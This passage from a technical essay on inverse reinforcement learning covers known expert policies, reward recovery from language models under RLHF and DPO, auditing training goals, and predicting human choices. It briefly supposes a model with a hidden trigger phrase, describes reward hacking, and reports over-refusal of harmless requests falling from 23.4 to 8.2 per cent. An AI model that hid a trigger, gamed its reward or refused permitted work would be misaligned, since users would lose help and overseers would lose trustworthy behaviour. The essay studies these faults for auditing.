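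The two kinds of pessimism give different guarantees. The expert is exactly optimal under every reward in PIRLO's inner set, but the set contains only short-sighted rewards when a deterministic expert supplies all the data. The rewards of Zhao and colleagues need not be short-sighted, but Lazzati and colleagues object that these rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the data came from a policy sufficiently similar to the expert's.

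### Cloning the expert first

A learner can also use behavioural cloning to train a policy that imitates the demonstrations, then treat the clone as the known policy. The learner can evaluate the clone in any state without querying the expert, so every method for known policies can run on it. How well this works depends on how often the clone differs from the expert and on what the learner computes.

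A standard argument gives the number of demonstrations. Suppose a deterministic expert follows one of $N$ possible policies, and the learner picks any of them that agrees with all $n$ demonstrations. Take a policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction $p$ of the expert's episodes. The chance that none of the demonstrations reveals this is at most $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. The chance that any such policy survives is therefore at most $Ne^{-pn}$, which is no more than $\delta$ once

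$$n \ge \frac{1}{p}\log\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

The expert and the clone behave identically except in a fraction $p$ of episodes, where their returns differ by at most $2H$. Their expected returns under any reward therefore differ by at most $2Hp$. To guarantee an accuracy of 0.1 when $H = 10$, $p$ must be at most 0.005.

If the learner knows that the operator services the machine when the reading is above some threshold, with a million possible thresholds at each of the ten steps, then $N = 10^{60}$ and about 28,000 demonstrations are enough for $\delta = 0.05$. If the operator may do anything at any of the million readings, then $N = 2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ and the formula gives 1.4 billion demonstrations. Cloning therefore avoids the dependence on the number of states only if the learner already knows much about the form of the policy. The number of demonstrations grows with $1/\epsilon$, compared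 with $1/\epsilon^2$ for CATY-IRL, but the learner also has to estimate the clone's return from its exploration data.

Imitation learning methods that also use the dynamics can need fewer demonstrations than plain cloning. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that one such result could reduce the number needed for a deterministic expert in a finite MDP from order $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ to $H^{3/2}S/\epsilon^2$, which is still proportional to $S$.

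A clone that rarely differs from the expert is good enough for grading rewards, because (non)compatibility depends only on average returns, but not for recovering the exact feasible set. If a clone of the odd expert misses the expert's one deviation, a learner that treats the clone as the known policy obtains the half-line $\theta \ge 0$ when the true set is a single point. Conversely, if the expert always takes $a_1$ but the clone takes $a_2$ in one state, the learner wrongly discards every reward except zero.

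Clones that output probabilities, as most neural networks do, usually give every action a positive probability, even if it is only one in a billion. An optimal expert with such a policy would have to be indifferent between all actions in every state it visits, so the learner would keep only rewards under which no choice matters. The learner could round small probabilities down to zero, but it would then have to decide whether the expert takes an action with a probability of 0.001 once in a thousand times or never.

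## AI systems as experts whose policy can be read

When the expert is a computer program and the learner has that program, the learner can use the expert's policy directly instead of estimating it with a clone.

### Programs, weights and interfaces

Hand-written controllers are the simplest case because a programmer can read the rule, such as a service threshold or feedback gain, in the source code.

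A trained neural network contains no such rule. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. But anyone who has the weights can compute the action probabilities at any state, given enough computing time.

Many developers keep the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through an interface. If the interface returns only the model's chosen actions, the learner has to estimate the policy from samples. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely actions. Suppose one lists the 20 most likely actions, the first with probability 0.7 and the last with probability 0.001. If the expert is soft-optimal, the learner can compute the exact differences between the Q-values of the listed actions. An unlisted action has probability at most 0.001, so its Q-value is at least 6.55 below that of the first action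 and may be far lower. If the expert is optimal, the learner needs to determine only whether each action has probability zero, and it cannot do this for unlisted actions.

### Searching a policy that is already known

A learner that can evaluate a policy at any state may still not know what the policy does at every state. If a network controls the machine and there are a million possible readings, the learner can evaluate the network on all of them. But if 300 on-off switches describe the state, there are $2^{300}$ states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many for any computer to go through.

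Reading the policy's program does not always make the feasible set easy to compute. Any logical formula about the switches can serve as a policy that takes $a_2$ when the formula is true and $a_1$ otherwise. In the environment of the lower bound for expert queries, where $a_1$ has the same reward $\theta$ in every state, the feasible set is $\theta \ge 0$ if no setting of the switches makes the formula true, but contains only the zero reward if some settings make it true and others do not. Computing the feasible set therefore requires finding out whether any setting makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every formula. The same difficulty applies to neural networks, since they can compute any such formula.

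Knowing the policy exactly removes the need for expert samples, but in the worst case the learner may need an infeasible amount of computing time instead. However, existing solvers settle many large formulas quickly, and a linear controller requires no search.

The search is also unnecessary if the learner only wants to grade rewards by (non)compatibility, which depends on average returns. In the same environment, a learner can run the policy at 1,000 random states and estimate how often it takes $a_2$ to within about three percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The same sample size gives this accuracy whether there are a million states or $2^{300}$.

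### Text generation as a decision problem

When the expert is a language model, a learner can know the dynamics as well as the policy. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A program then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. The user's text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion.

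*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model's text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Each action appends the chosen token to the text, so the learner knows the dynamics without exploring. If it also has the model's weights, it needs neither expert samples nor exploration episodes.

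With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible completions of 20 tokens. That creates too many states for the method of Shehab and colleagues, which sets up one linear equation for every combination of state, action and step. A learner can still work out the reward of one completion, because that involves only the 20 states the completion passes through.

The learner cannot check every prompt. Suppose a model behaves normally except after one five-token phrase. There are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such phrases, and testing a million per second would take about 10 billion years. A learner with no hint about the phrase would need some way to find it other than trying them all.

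### The reward of a whole completion

In text generation there is only one possible next state, and no discounting is necessary because completions have limited length. With $\lambda = 1$, the closed form for a soft-optimal expert, with its free function $\nu$, therefore gives the reward for adding token $a$ to text $s$ as

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + \nu(s) - \nu(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the longer text. When we add up these rewards over a completion, every intermediate value of $\nu$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel. Since $\nu$ is zero once the text has ended, the total for a completion $y$ of a prompt $x$ is

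$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) + \nu(x).$$

The reward of a completion is thus its log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two completions of the same prompt, so the known policy determines all such comparisons, but it does not determine comparisons between completions of different prompts.

The policy also doesn't determine how the reward is divided among the tokens. A completion of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a total probability of 0.2 and a log-probability of −1.61. If $\nu$ is zero throughout, the first token has a reward of −0.69 and the second −0.92. If $\nu$ is instead 1 after the first token, the rewards are −1.69 and 0.08. The total is the same, but the second token now seems better than the first.

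The logits do not resolve this, even though they act as Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all the logits at a state changes the Q-values but not the policy. A learner that reads token rewards from the raw logits therefore uses a $\nu$ that training has left largely arbitrary.

The closed form always produces some reward, so even a model with random weights that outputs gibberish is soft-optimal for some reward. The existence of such a reward is therefore not evidence that a model pursues a goal.

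### The same probabilities under different behavioural models

Developers often train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of completions. They then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. The expected penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own completions. The best policy under this objective is

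$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

There is again a term that depends only on the prompt, but the learner now compares the model's probabilities with the reference's.

Assuming an entropy bonus rather than a penalty for leaving the reference can reverse which completion has the higher inferred reward. Suppose two completions of a prompt have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 under the model and 0.3 and 0.05 under the reference. With an entropy bonus, the first has the higher reward, by $\log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$. With the penalty, the second has the higher reward, by $\log 2 - \log(2/3) = 1.10$, because training has made it more common and the first rarer. An optimal expert with no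 bonus or penalty would produce both completions only if they were equally good.

| Behavioural model | Completion with the higher reward | Difference (with $\lambda = \beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Neither | 0 |
| Entropy bonus | First | 0.69 |
| Penalty for leaving the reference | Second | 1.10 |

The probabilities don't determine which of these rows is correct. The second and third describe the same behaviour, because a penalty for leaving the reference is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The entropy version includes this extra term in the reward, and the penalty version leaves it out. The penalty version is the natural choice for an auditor who wants to know what RLHF added to a model, but it requires the reference model as well as the final one. The entropy version can be used for a model trained only to predict text, but its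 reward then measures little more than how typical a text is.

### Rewards computed from token probabilities

Rafailov and colleagues studied models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the reference-model formula in reverse. DPO writes the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and adjusts the language model until these rewards predict which of two completions people chose, so there is no separate reward model.

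They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed it to give a false salary and a more senior position. The token rewards changed mainly at the false salary and position, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This evidence is a handful of examples rather than a measurement, and a different $\nu$ would have divided the same total reward differently among the tokens.

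Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether searching for likelier text amounts to searching for higher reward, as the theory implies. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and extends the likeliest ones. They measured the share of summaries, in a test on 256 posts, that GPT-4 judged better than the human-preferred summary. Keeping five candidates raised this share by 10 to 15 per cent. With more than five, the share fell and the summaries became much longer. They interpret this as a sign of over-optimisation, in which a strong search exploits errors in the learned reward.

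The reward $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over the reference model's own completions, is always zero or negative, and it falls as training moves the model away from the reference. A good completion can therefore have a negative reward, and only the difference in reward between completions of the same prompt is meaningful.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the entropy version to models trained to predict text. In their theory the expert is the unknown source of the training text, and the language model is a clone of it. They prove that the error in any predicted preference between two completions is at most

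$$\frac{\alpha H}{2}\,\varepsilon_\pi,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the entropy bonus, $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. With $\alpha = 1$ and completions of 200 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token already gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. If the language model itself is the expert, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is zero.

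The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to choose the better of two responses in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Adding up the token rewards was 70.2 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four models trained on preference data. Other methods that used the same language model without further training scored between 44.2 and 64.6 per cent. The high average comes mostly from chat, where the method scored 84.7 per cent and the best trained model scored 69.5. The trained model did better on mathematics, code and safety. On the hardest pairs, the method scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing.

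The reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. When Li and colleagues gave the model a description of an academic expert, its accuracy on preferences about academic answers was 77 per cent. With the same weights but a description of an entertainment expert, accuracy on the same answers fell to 30 per cent, so the ranking was wrong more often than right. A reward that an auditor computes from a model therefore applies to one set of instructions, and other instructions may give nearly the opposite ranking.

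Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the reward computed from its own probabilities. Its average score on five tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. Some of this gain may come from making already likely answers more likely, which helps when the model's most likely answers tend to be correct. That condition can fail, and Liang, Li and colleagues warn in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* that confidence scores derived from token probabilities are often miscalibrated.

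### Rewards inferred from samples of text

Most attempts to audit a model's training goal compare completions sampled before and after training instead of using the model's probabilities. This also works when the weights are private. Researchers usually train the model themselves on a known reward so that they can check the inferred goal against it.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then paired non-toxic completions from the trained model with toxic ones from the original model. They fitted a linear reward on the original model's internal representation of the text to score the non-toxic completion in each pair higher than the toxic one by a margin.

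The recovered rewards classified 84 per cent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. These figures are hard to interpret as evidence about the training goal, because the pairs were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic text and a classifier could have learned the distinction from the sorting alone.

Retraining with the recovered reward is a more direct check. The smaller model produced toxic continuations for 12.4 per cent of prompts before RLHF, 6.7 per cent after RLHF with the true reward and 6.2 per cent after RLHF with the recovered one. For the larger model the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The original training had changed the larger model little, so there was little to recover. Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but gave quite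 different scores. Some of the differences may be only in level or scale, which would not affect how the rewards rank completions.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs that a recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and report better results than earlier methods on the same kind of task.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They treat a whole completion as one action and assume that the reward is linear in fixed features of the text. They update the distribution using pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from the original. They apply the method to models with 70 million to 8 billion weights, processing the pairs in five rounds.

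The distribution narrowed with each round. When Bou and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on the average reward after the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text remained fluent. A reward can therefore sort existing completions well and still be a poor training target, because training produces new kinds of text that the reward has never scored.

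A narrow distribution is reassuring only if the assumptions behind it are correct. It measures uncertainty about the weights on the chosen features. If the features omit something the model was trained on, or if the behavioural model is wrong, more data will narrow the distribution around a wrong answer.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the behavioural model with a reference and recovers the log-ratio from samples. It trains a network to pick out the trained model's completion from among four reference completions for the same prompt. The best score for this task is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the network learns the reward without computing $Z(x)$, which would require a sum over all possible completions.

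They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, after training it on each of five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as 0.89 or above in every case. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the original models' in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference. In a separate test, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of completions to 0.89 with 50,000.

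With the weights of both models, a learner could compute the log-ratio for any completion without these pairs. A separate reward network can still help to diagnose and correct faults, however. Beigi and colleagues split its score into contributions from individual features, such as padding or needless caveats, and looked for features that were unusually active in examples of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. Penalising those features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the fault in advance, so it is less suited to finding faults that nobody has thought of.

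### Tools, sampling settings and hidden reasoning

Language models increasingly use tools such as search engines, and the dynamics are no longer known when they do. After the model writes a search query, the next state contains text that the model did not choose. The values of $\nu$ then no longer cancel, because the reward for the query subtracts the expected value of $\nu$ at the next state, while the following reward adds the value of $\nu$ at the state that actually occurred.

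Suppose a tool returns a useful result or an error, each with probability one half, and $\nu$ is 2 after a useful result and 0 after an error, so its mean is 1. If the model's own tokens are equally likely in two transcripts, the one with the useful result gains 2 − 1 = 1 and the one with the error gains 0 − 1 = −1, so their total rewards differ by 2. If $\nu$ were zero after both results, the totals would be equal. To compare the transcripts, the learner has to choose $\nu$ and estimate how often the tool fails. A user's replies in a conversation have the same effect.

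The policy that produces the text can also differ from the one that the weights define. Users often change the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. If the two completions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 are single tokens, the odds between them are 2 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 16 to 1 at 0.25. The odds under the reference are 6 to 1 at its normal temperature. A learner who compares the model with these reference odds would conclude that the second completion has the higher reward by 1.10 if the model's temperature is 1, but that the first does by 0.98 if it is 0.25.

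Developers also wrap models in programs, known as scaffolding, that add instructions, request several drafts or discard some of the answers. The expert is then the whole system. Even without scaffolding, many models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The learner can compute the probability of a particular passage together with its answer, but the probability of the answer alone is a sum over all the passages that could lead to it. The learner can't compute this sum exactly and has to estimate it from samples.

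Finally, the formulas assume that training has reached the best policy for some reward of interest, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. If the true rewards of two completions differ by 2, in units of $\beta$, and training stops when their log-ratios differ by 1, the learner infers half the true difference. The error can be worse for completions that never appeared in training. Their probabilities changed only because the model generalised from other text, so their log-ratios may have little to do with the reward they would have received. Similarly, when Joselowitz and colleagues applied their method to models whose RLHF had gone badly, the recovered reward for the smaller model was right only about half the time.

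Reasoning passages allow a partial check of this assumption. If the training reward depended only on the final answer, then at the best policy $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a passage and its answer together equals $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, so every passage that leads to the same answer should have the same log-ratio. A learner with both sets of weights can compute this log-ratio for as many passages as it likes. If two passages with the same answer give 1.2 and −0.4, either training stopped short of the best policy or the reward depended on more than the answer.

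## Whether a human being's policy can be known

Nobody can read a person's policy directly, as they can a neural network's. A learner who claims to know a person's policy assumes that the person acts on a state the learner can describe, that a fixed rule maps states to actions, that this rule covers situations the person has never encountered, and that the learner can find out what the rule is.

### What the person acts on

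In an MDP, the expert's choice depends only on the current state and step, but people also act on what they remember. Suppose the operator services the machine after two bad readings in a row. If the learner's state contains only the current reading, the operator will seem to act at random, because after the same reading they service the machine on some days and run it on others.

Chess is a good test of this effect because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained neural networks to predict the moves people make. A small network predicted 54.0 per cent of moves from the current position alone and 55.4 per cent when also given the previous seven positions. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since players make plans and carry them out. But earlier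 moves also show what kind of player made them, so some of it may reflect differences between people.

A learner can account for memory by adding the past to the state, but this greatly increases the number of states. If 20 yes-or-no features describe the machine at each moment, the current description and the previous seven contain 160 features, which allow about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ states.

When the learner's description of the state is wrong, the error can carry over into the inferred reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) inferred travellers' preferences from the routes they took. In Nottingham, the map data marked one road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the method added a large positive reward to the gated stretch. This usefully corrected for the map's error,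 but it did not reflect a preference for gates, and the reward would still favour routes through the gate if someone closed it.

### Whether the rule stays the same

People learn, so their response to the same situation changes. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and keeps an estimate of what each one pays. After each play, the estimate for that machine moves halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Both estimates start at 0.5, and the person chooses by the soft-optimal formula, with the estimates as Q-values and $\lambda = 0.4$. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) simulates a learner with this model and these settings. After the first play, the person chooses the same machine again with probability 0.65 if it won and 0.35 if it lost.

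A person choosing between two machines may choose differently as their estimates change, even though the machines look the same. A learner who knows how the person updates those estimates can add them to the state, which makes the policy fixed again. Otherwise, a policy fitted to last month's choices may be wrong this month. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) took the training games of their best-documented chess players from a single year because strength and style change over time.

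Fatigue raises a similar problem. A policy in an MDP can change from step to step, so it can describe an operator who tires in the same way on every shift. But if the operator's tiredness depends on how well they slept, the state should include sleep as well. Time pressure also affects what people do. Both chess papers leave out positions in which a player has less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are noisier, so their results describe the players' policy only when the players have some time to think.

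Tang and colleagues point out that the same player does not always make the same move in the same position. This is compatible with a fixed policy that gives each of those moves a positive probability. But the player may also have had a reason for choosing differently that the record omits, and the moves alone may not show which explanation is right.

### Situations the person has never met

A program returns an action for any valid input, but a human operator may have no settled response to a fire in the machine until one breaks out.

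Lazzati and colleagues' definition of the feasible set helps a little, because it does not depend on what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches. But a state that a person has not reached yet may still be reachable. If a fire has a small positive probability, what an operator would do in a fire affects the feasible set, even if the operator has worked for thirty years without seeing one.

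An easier question is whether a model of a person can predict what that person does in situations that are new to the model but familiar to the person. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with eight elite chess players by training a model of each one only on games against outsiders, letting the models play each other, and comparing the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. One method mainly brought the share of wins, draws and losses closer to the real one, and another mainly improved the choice of openings. With the second method, matching each model to the right player fit the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments. Some of a player's habits therefore carry over to opponents absent from the training games, but the models recovered the players' behavior only partially. The models also could not resign or agree to a draw, as real players can.

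### The cost of asking

The direct way to learn a person's policy is to ask. Suppose the 20 yes-or-no features record whether the machine is hot, whether it is noisy, whether a spare part is in stock, and so on. There are then

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

states. If the operator needs five seconds to say what they would do in each, all the answers take 5,242,880 seconds, or about 61 days without a break. At eight hours a day, it takes 182 days. Every further feature doubles the time, so 30 features would take about 170 years.

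One answer per state is not enough if the operator acts partly at random. A 95 per cent chance of seeing an action that the operator takes 5 per cent of the time requires asking each question 59 times, which would take almost ten years. This calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, but people remember what they said and may repeat it to be consistent. After a few hours, the operator would be bored and tired, and might choose differently than at the machine.

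The learner needs far fewer questions if it knows what form the rule has. If the operator services the machine whenever a reading is above some threshold, the learner can locate that threshold among a million possible readings with 20 questions, because each answer halves the range. This takes less than two minutes. If the decision depends on only five of the 20 features and the learner knows which five, it has 32 cases to ask about, which takes less than three minutes. Both results depend on the assumed form being right. If the operator makes an exception for one odd combination of features, the learner will miss it unless it asks about that combination.

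### What people say and what they do

In the theory, an expert query returns an action that the expert would really take, but a person who is questioned describes what they would do in an imagined situation, without the noise, time pressure or consequences of the real one. Economists who compare hypothetical with real purchases often find that people say they would pay more than they actually do, a pattern known as hypothetical bias. Likewise, an operator may describe the approved procedure but do something quicker in practice.

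People's answers are also unstable. Hanna reports that Park and co-authors built language-model agents of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. On survey questions the agents had not seen, they matched people's answers 86 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the agents would match about 69 per cent. Because this result only compares answers with other answers, even a perfect score would not show that people do what they say.

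The Google Maps study gives some indirect evidence on the gap. Barnes and colleagues compared real trips with the fastest route and with a rule that adds hand-tuned penalties for things people supposedly dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine metropolitan areas, the fastest route matched 45.1 per cent of trips exactly. Adding the penalties lowered the figure to 44.8 per cent, while the best reward inferred from actual trips reached 55.6 per cent. A plausible account of what people avoid can therefore predict their routes no better than travel time alone. This doesn't show that riders would misreport their own preferences, because they did not write the penalties.

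### How well models predict people

Chess has some of the best data on human choices, with millions of recorded games and a rating for every player. The first of the Maia models (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020) predicted between 46 and 52 per cent of human moves, depending on the players' strength. In 2026, Maia-3, the largest of the networks that Monroe and colleagues trained for the same task, reached 57.1 per cent on 884,049 positions, compared with the previous best of 55.9 per cent.

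Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and intermediate players cannot rise much above 50 per cent, because these players are inconsistent. For strong players, they expect better models to improve accuracy further.

A low score does not by itself mean that the policy is unknown. If a player chooses between two moves by tossing a fair coin, someone who knows this policy exactly will still predict only about half of the moves. To separate the player's randomness from the model's errors, we would need to see the same player in the same position many times, which rarely happens in chess after the opening.

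All these figures are for a model of players in general, adjusted for their ratings. Tang and colleagues adapted such a model to individuals. With about 20 games from each player, its accuracy at predicting moves rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. Earlier methods had needed 5,000 games, or about 1,000 hours of play, for a comparable gain. With about 20 games per player, their system could also pick out the right player among 1,100 candidates 89 per cent of the time. So people play differently enough to be identified, but knowing who is playing improves the accuracy of move prediction by less than two percentage points.

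The broadest attempt to predict human choices is Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Their measure is the average negative log-likelihood, where a lower number means that the model gave higher probabilities to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44 and specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64 and 0.57 for the actual choice. (The accuracy of 64 per cent that Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives for the whole series of experiments comes from a single study of economic games.)

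Centaur also did better than the alternatives on experiments that were not in its training data. When the experiment had a new cover story, the typical probability was 0.60. On questions of logical reasoning, a subject that Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data, it was only 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the language model before that training.

Newer models show that Centaur had not reached the limit of what is predictable. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares several smaller models with it. In one planning task, a model with 4 billion parameters gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for Centaur. In another version of the task, the two were about equal. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses differences between people by training a model to predict what a participant will do in one task from what they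 did in another.

The Google Maps study, which covers choices outside the laboratory, is much larger, with a road network of 200 million states and 110 million training routes. The inferred reward predicted the exact route for 49.6 per cent of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned rule. Predicting a whole route is harder than predicting one move. For example, on a route with 20 independent choices, a model that gets each one right 96.6 per cent of the time will get the whole route right only about half the time.

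Even this much data covers very little of the policy, because a driver's choice at a junction depends on the destination. With 200 million road segments, there are $4 \times 10^{16}$ combinations of current segment and destination. If every training route passed through 100 segments, the data would contain at most one combination in 3.6 million. Barnes and colleagues avoid this problem by learning a reward for each part of the network, which a planner can use to compute a route to any destination.

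The data also combine the choices of many drivers. If half of them always take the motorway and the other half always take the back road, the combined policy takes each with probability one half. Both the optimal and the soft-optimal model then imply that the two roads are equally good, although no driver thinks so. Barnes and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting separate rewards for different regions, and these rewards predict worse outside their own region. They suggest modelling individual travellers next.

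### What Centaur's critics dispute

Some critics question whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that it would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. This is not a serious objection for inverse reinforcement learning, because a learner can use a person's policy without knowing how the mind produces it.

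A more relevant objection is that Centaur may give the right answers for reasons that hold only in familiar experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) argue that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. According to Live Science, they think it learned statistical shortcuts instead of responding to what the questions mean. Science (2025) reports that other critics found it could recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. If the critics are right, its predictions could fail in new situations, where a learner would most want to use them.

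Namazova and colleagues raise a different problem. Centaur's main scores come from predicting a person's next choice given all of that person's earlier ones. They instead let it run on its own, so that each choice followed from its own previous choices. In a task with two options, where the better one changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made many more errors than people do.

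The evidence on this point is mixed. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run on its own in a two-option exploration task, where it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left. For the switching task, their standard of comparison was simulated choices, not human ones. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories built on Centaur's simulated participants can carry over to real people, based on ten human experiments that were not used to build the theories.

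### Why a good average is not enough

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that repeats the person's last choice. Suppose a person chooses the first option 53 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the second for the remaining 47 trials. Given the first choice, the model predicts 98 of the other 99 correctly. It misses only the switch, the one choice that shows the person cares about the payoff. A learner who took this model for the person's policy would conclude that the person sticks with the same option whatever it pays.

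The same thing can happen with rare states. Suppose an alarm goes off in one shift out of 10,000, and the operator always stops the machine when it does. A model that gives stopping a probability of only 0.01 in that state is badly wrong about the alarm. But if it is perfect everywhere else, the error adds only

$$\frac{-\log 0.01}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0005$$

to its average negative log-likelihood. Centaur's scores are given to two decimal places, so an error of this size would not show. To see the operator respond to 30 alarms, the learner would need records of about 300,000 shifts.

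Like a clone's rare differences from the expert, an error this rare is harmless for grading rewards in the same factory but can completely change the exact feasible set. The error also matters if someone uses the model in another factory, where an older machine sets off the alarm in one shift out of five. The model's error in the alarm state is no larger there, but it affects 2,000 times as many shifts.

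### Where the assumption comes close to holding

The assumption that a person's policy is known is most plausible when there are few states and the person meets all of them often. A learner can ask about 32 cases in a few minutes and then compare the answers with what the person does. In routine work, observation alone may be enough. If a clerk handles the same kind of form 20 times a day, an observer sees 5,000 examples in a year of 250 working days. If the clerk did the same thing every time, and the clerk's habits are stable, we can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of doing anything else is below 0.06 per cent. This doesn't prove that the probability is zero, but it is close enough for many purposes.

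Written protocols come closer still, because the policy exists as a text. If a protocol requires the operator to stop the machine whenever the temperature exceeds 80 degrees, the learner knows the prescribed action at every temperature. Operators may not follow the protocol, so the learner has to check how often they depart from it. Many protocols also leave some cases to judgement, and the text gives no policy for those cases. Even when the operator follows the protocol exactly, the inferred reward may describe the aims of the protocol's writers, not the operator's.

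Engineers can also record a skilled operator and fit a controller to the data. In the temperature example, they might find that the operator removes about half of each deviation and set the controller's gain to 0.5, which implies a state cost of exactly 0.5. But this is the controller's cost, and the operator may behave differently in ways the fit doesn't show. For example, the operator might ignore deviations of less than one degree because small corrections aren't worth the trouble, and a straight line fitted mostly to large deviations would miss this. If the controller then takes over the job, its policy is fully known because it is a program.

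## What a known policy leaves open when the expert makes mistakes

A learner with a table of what a person would do in every situation could predict the person perfectly. To infer what the person wants, it would still have to decide which actions in the table are mistakes.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano posed this problem in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. Each entry depends on the whole sequence, so the table accounts for memory and learning. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the human wants. This is the easy version because it leaves out the difficulty of collecting data and computing an answer.

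Christiano gives several reasons to think the problem remains hard. An accurate model of a person is enough to build an agent that does what the person does. Building an agent that does better also requires a model of the person's mistakes, to identify which parts of their behaviour to drop. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts everything the person does. If two models of the person's mistakes both reproduce the table, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

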